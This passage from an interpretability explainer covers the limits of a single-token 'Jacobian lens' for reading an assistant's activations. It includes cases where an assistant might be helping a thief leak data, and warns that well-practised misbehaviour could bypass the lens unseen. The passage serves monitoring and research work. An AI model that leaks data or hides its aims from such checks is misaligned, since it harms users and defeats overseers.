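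### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

The results with "BUT", "damn" and "fake" all depend on the Jacobian lens, which covers only single tokens. It shows "prompt injection" as two separate words, and presumably would do the same with "data leak". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score whole phrases against an activation. An engineer could try it on "stop the leak" and "cause the leak", though an assistant that guards against leaks has reason to represent both.

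The lens also doesn't show how the words it lists are related. *Verbalizable Representations* gives the example of a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight". A list with "thief", "assistant", "stop" and "leak" might come from an assistant that is stopping a thief or from one that is helping a thief evade whoever is trying to stop the leak.

Finally, a small set of the lens's directions can describe only part of an activation, never more than 10 per cent of its variance. The study found that well-practised tasks can bypass this part, and its researchers warn that well-practised misbehaviour might too. A missing "BUT" is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is content to leak. Similarly, if the engineer strengthens the lens's direction for "leak" and nothing happens, the assistant may be indifferent to leaks, or its aim may depend on a representation of leaks that the lens doesn't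 cover. Before concluding indifference, the engineer should repeat the test with a concept vector and with SAE features.
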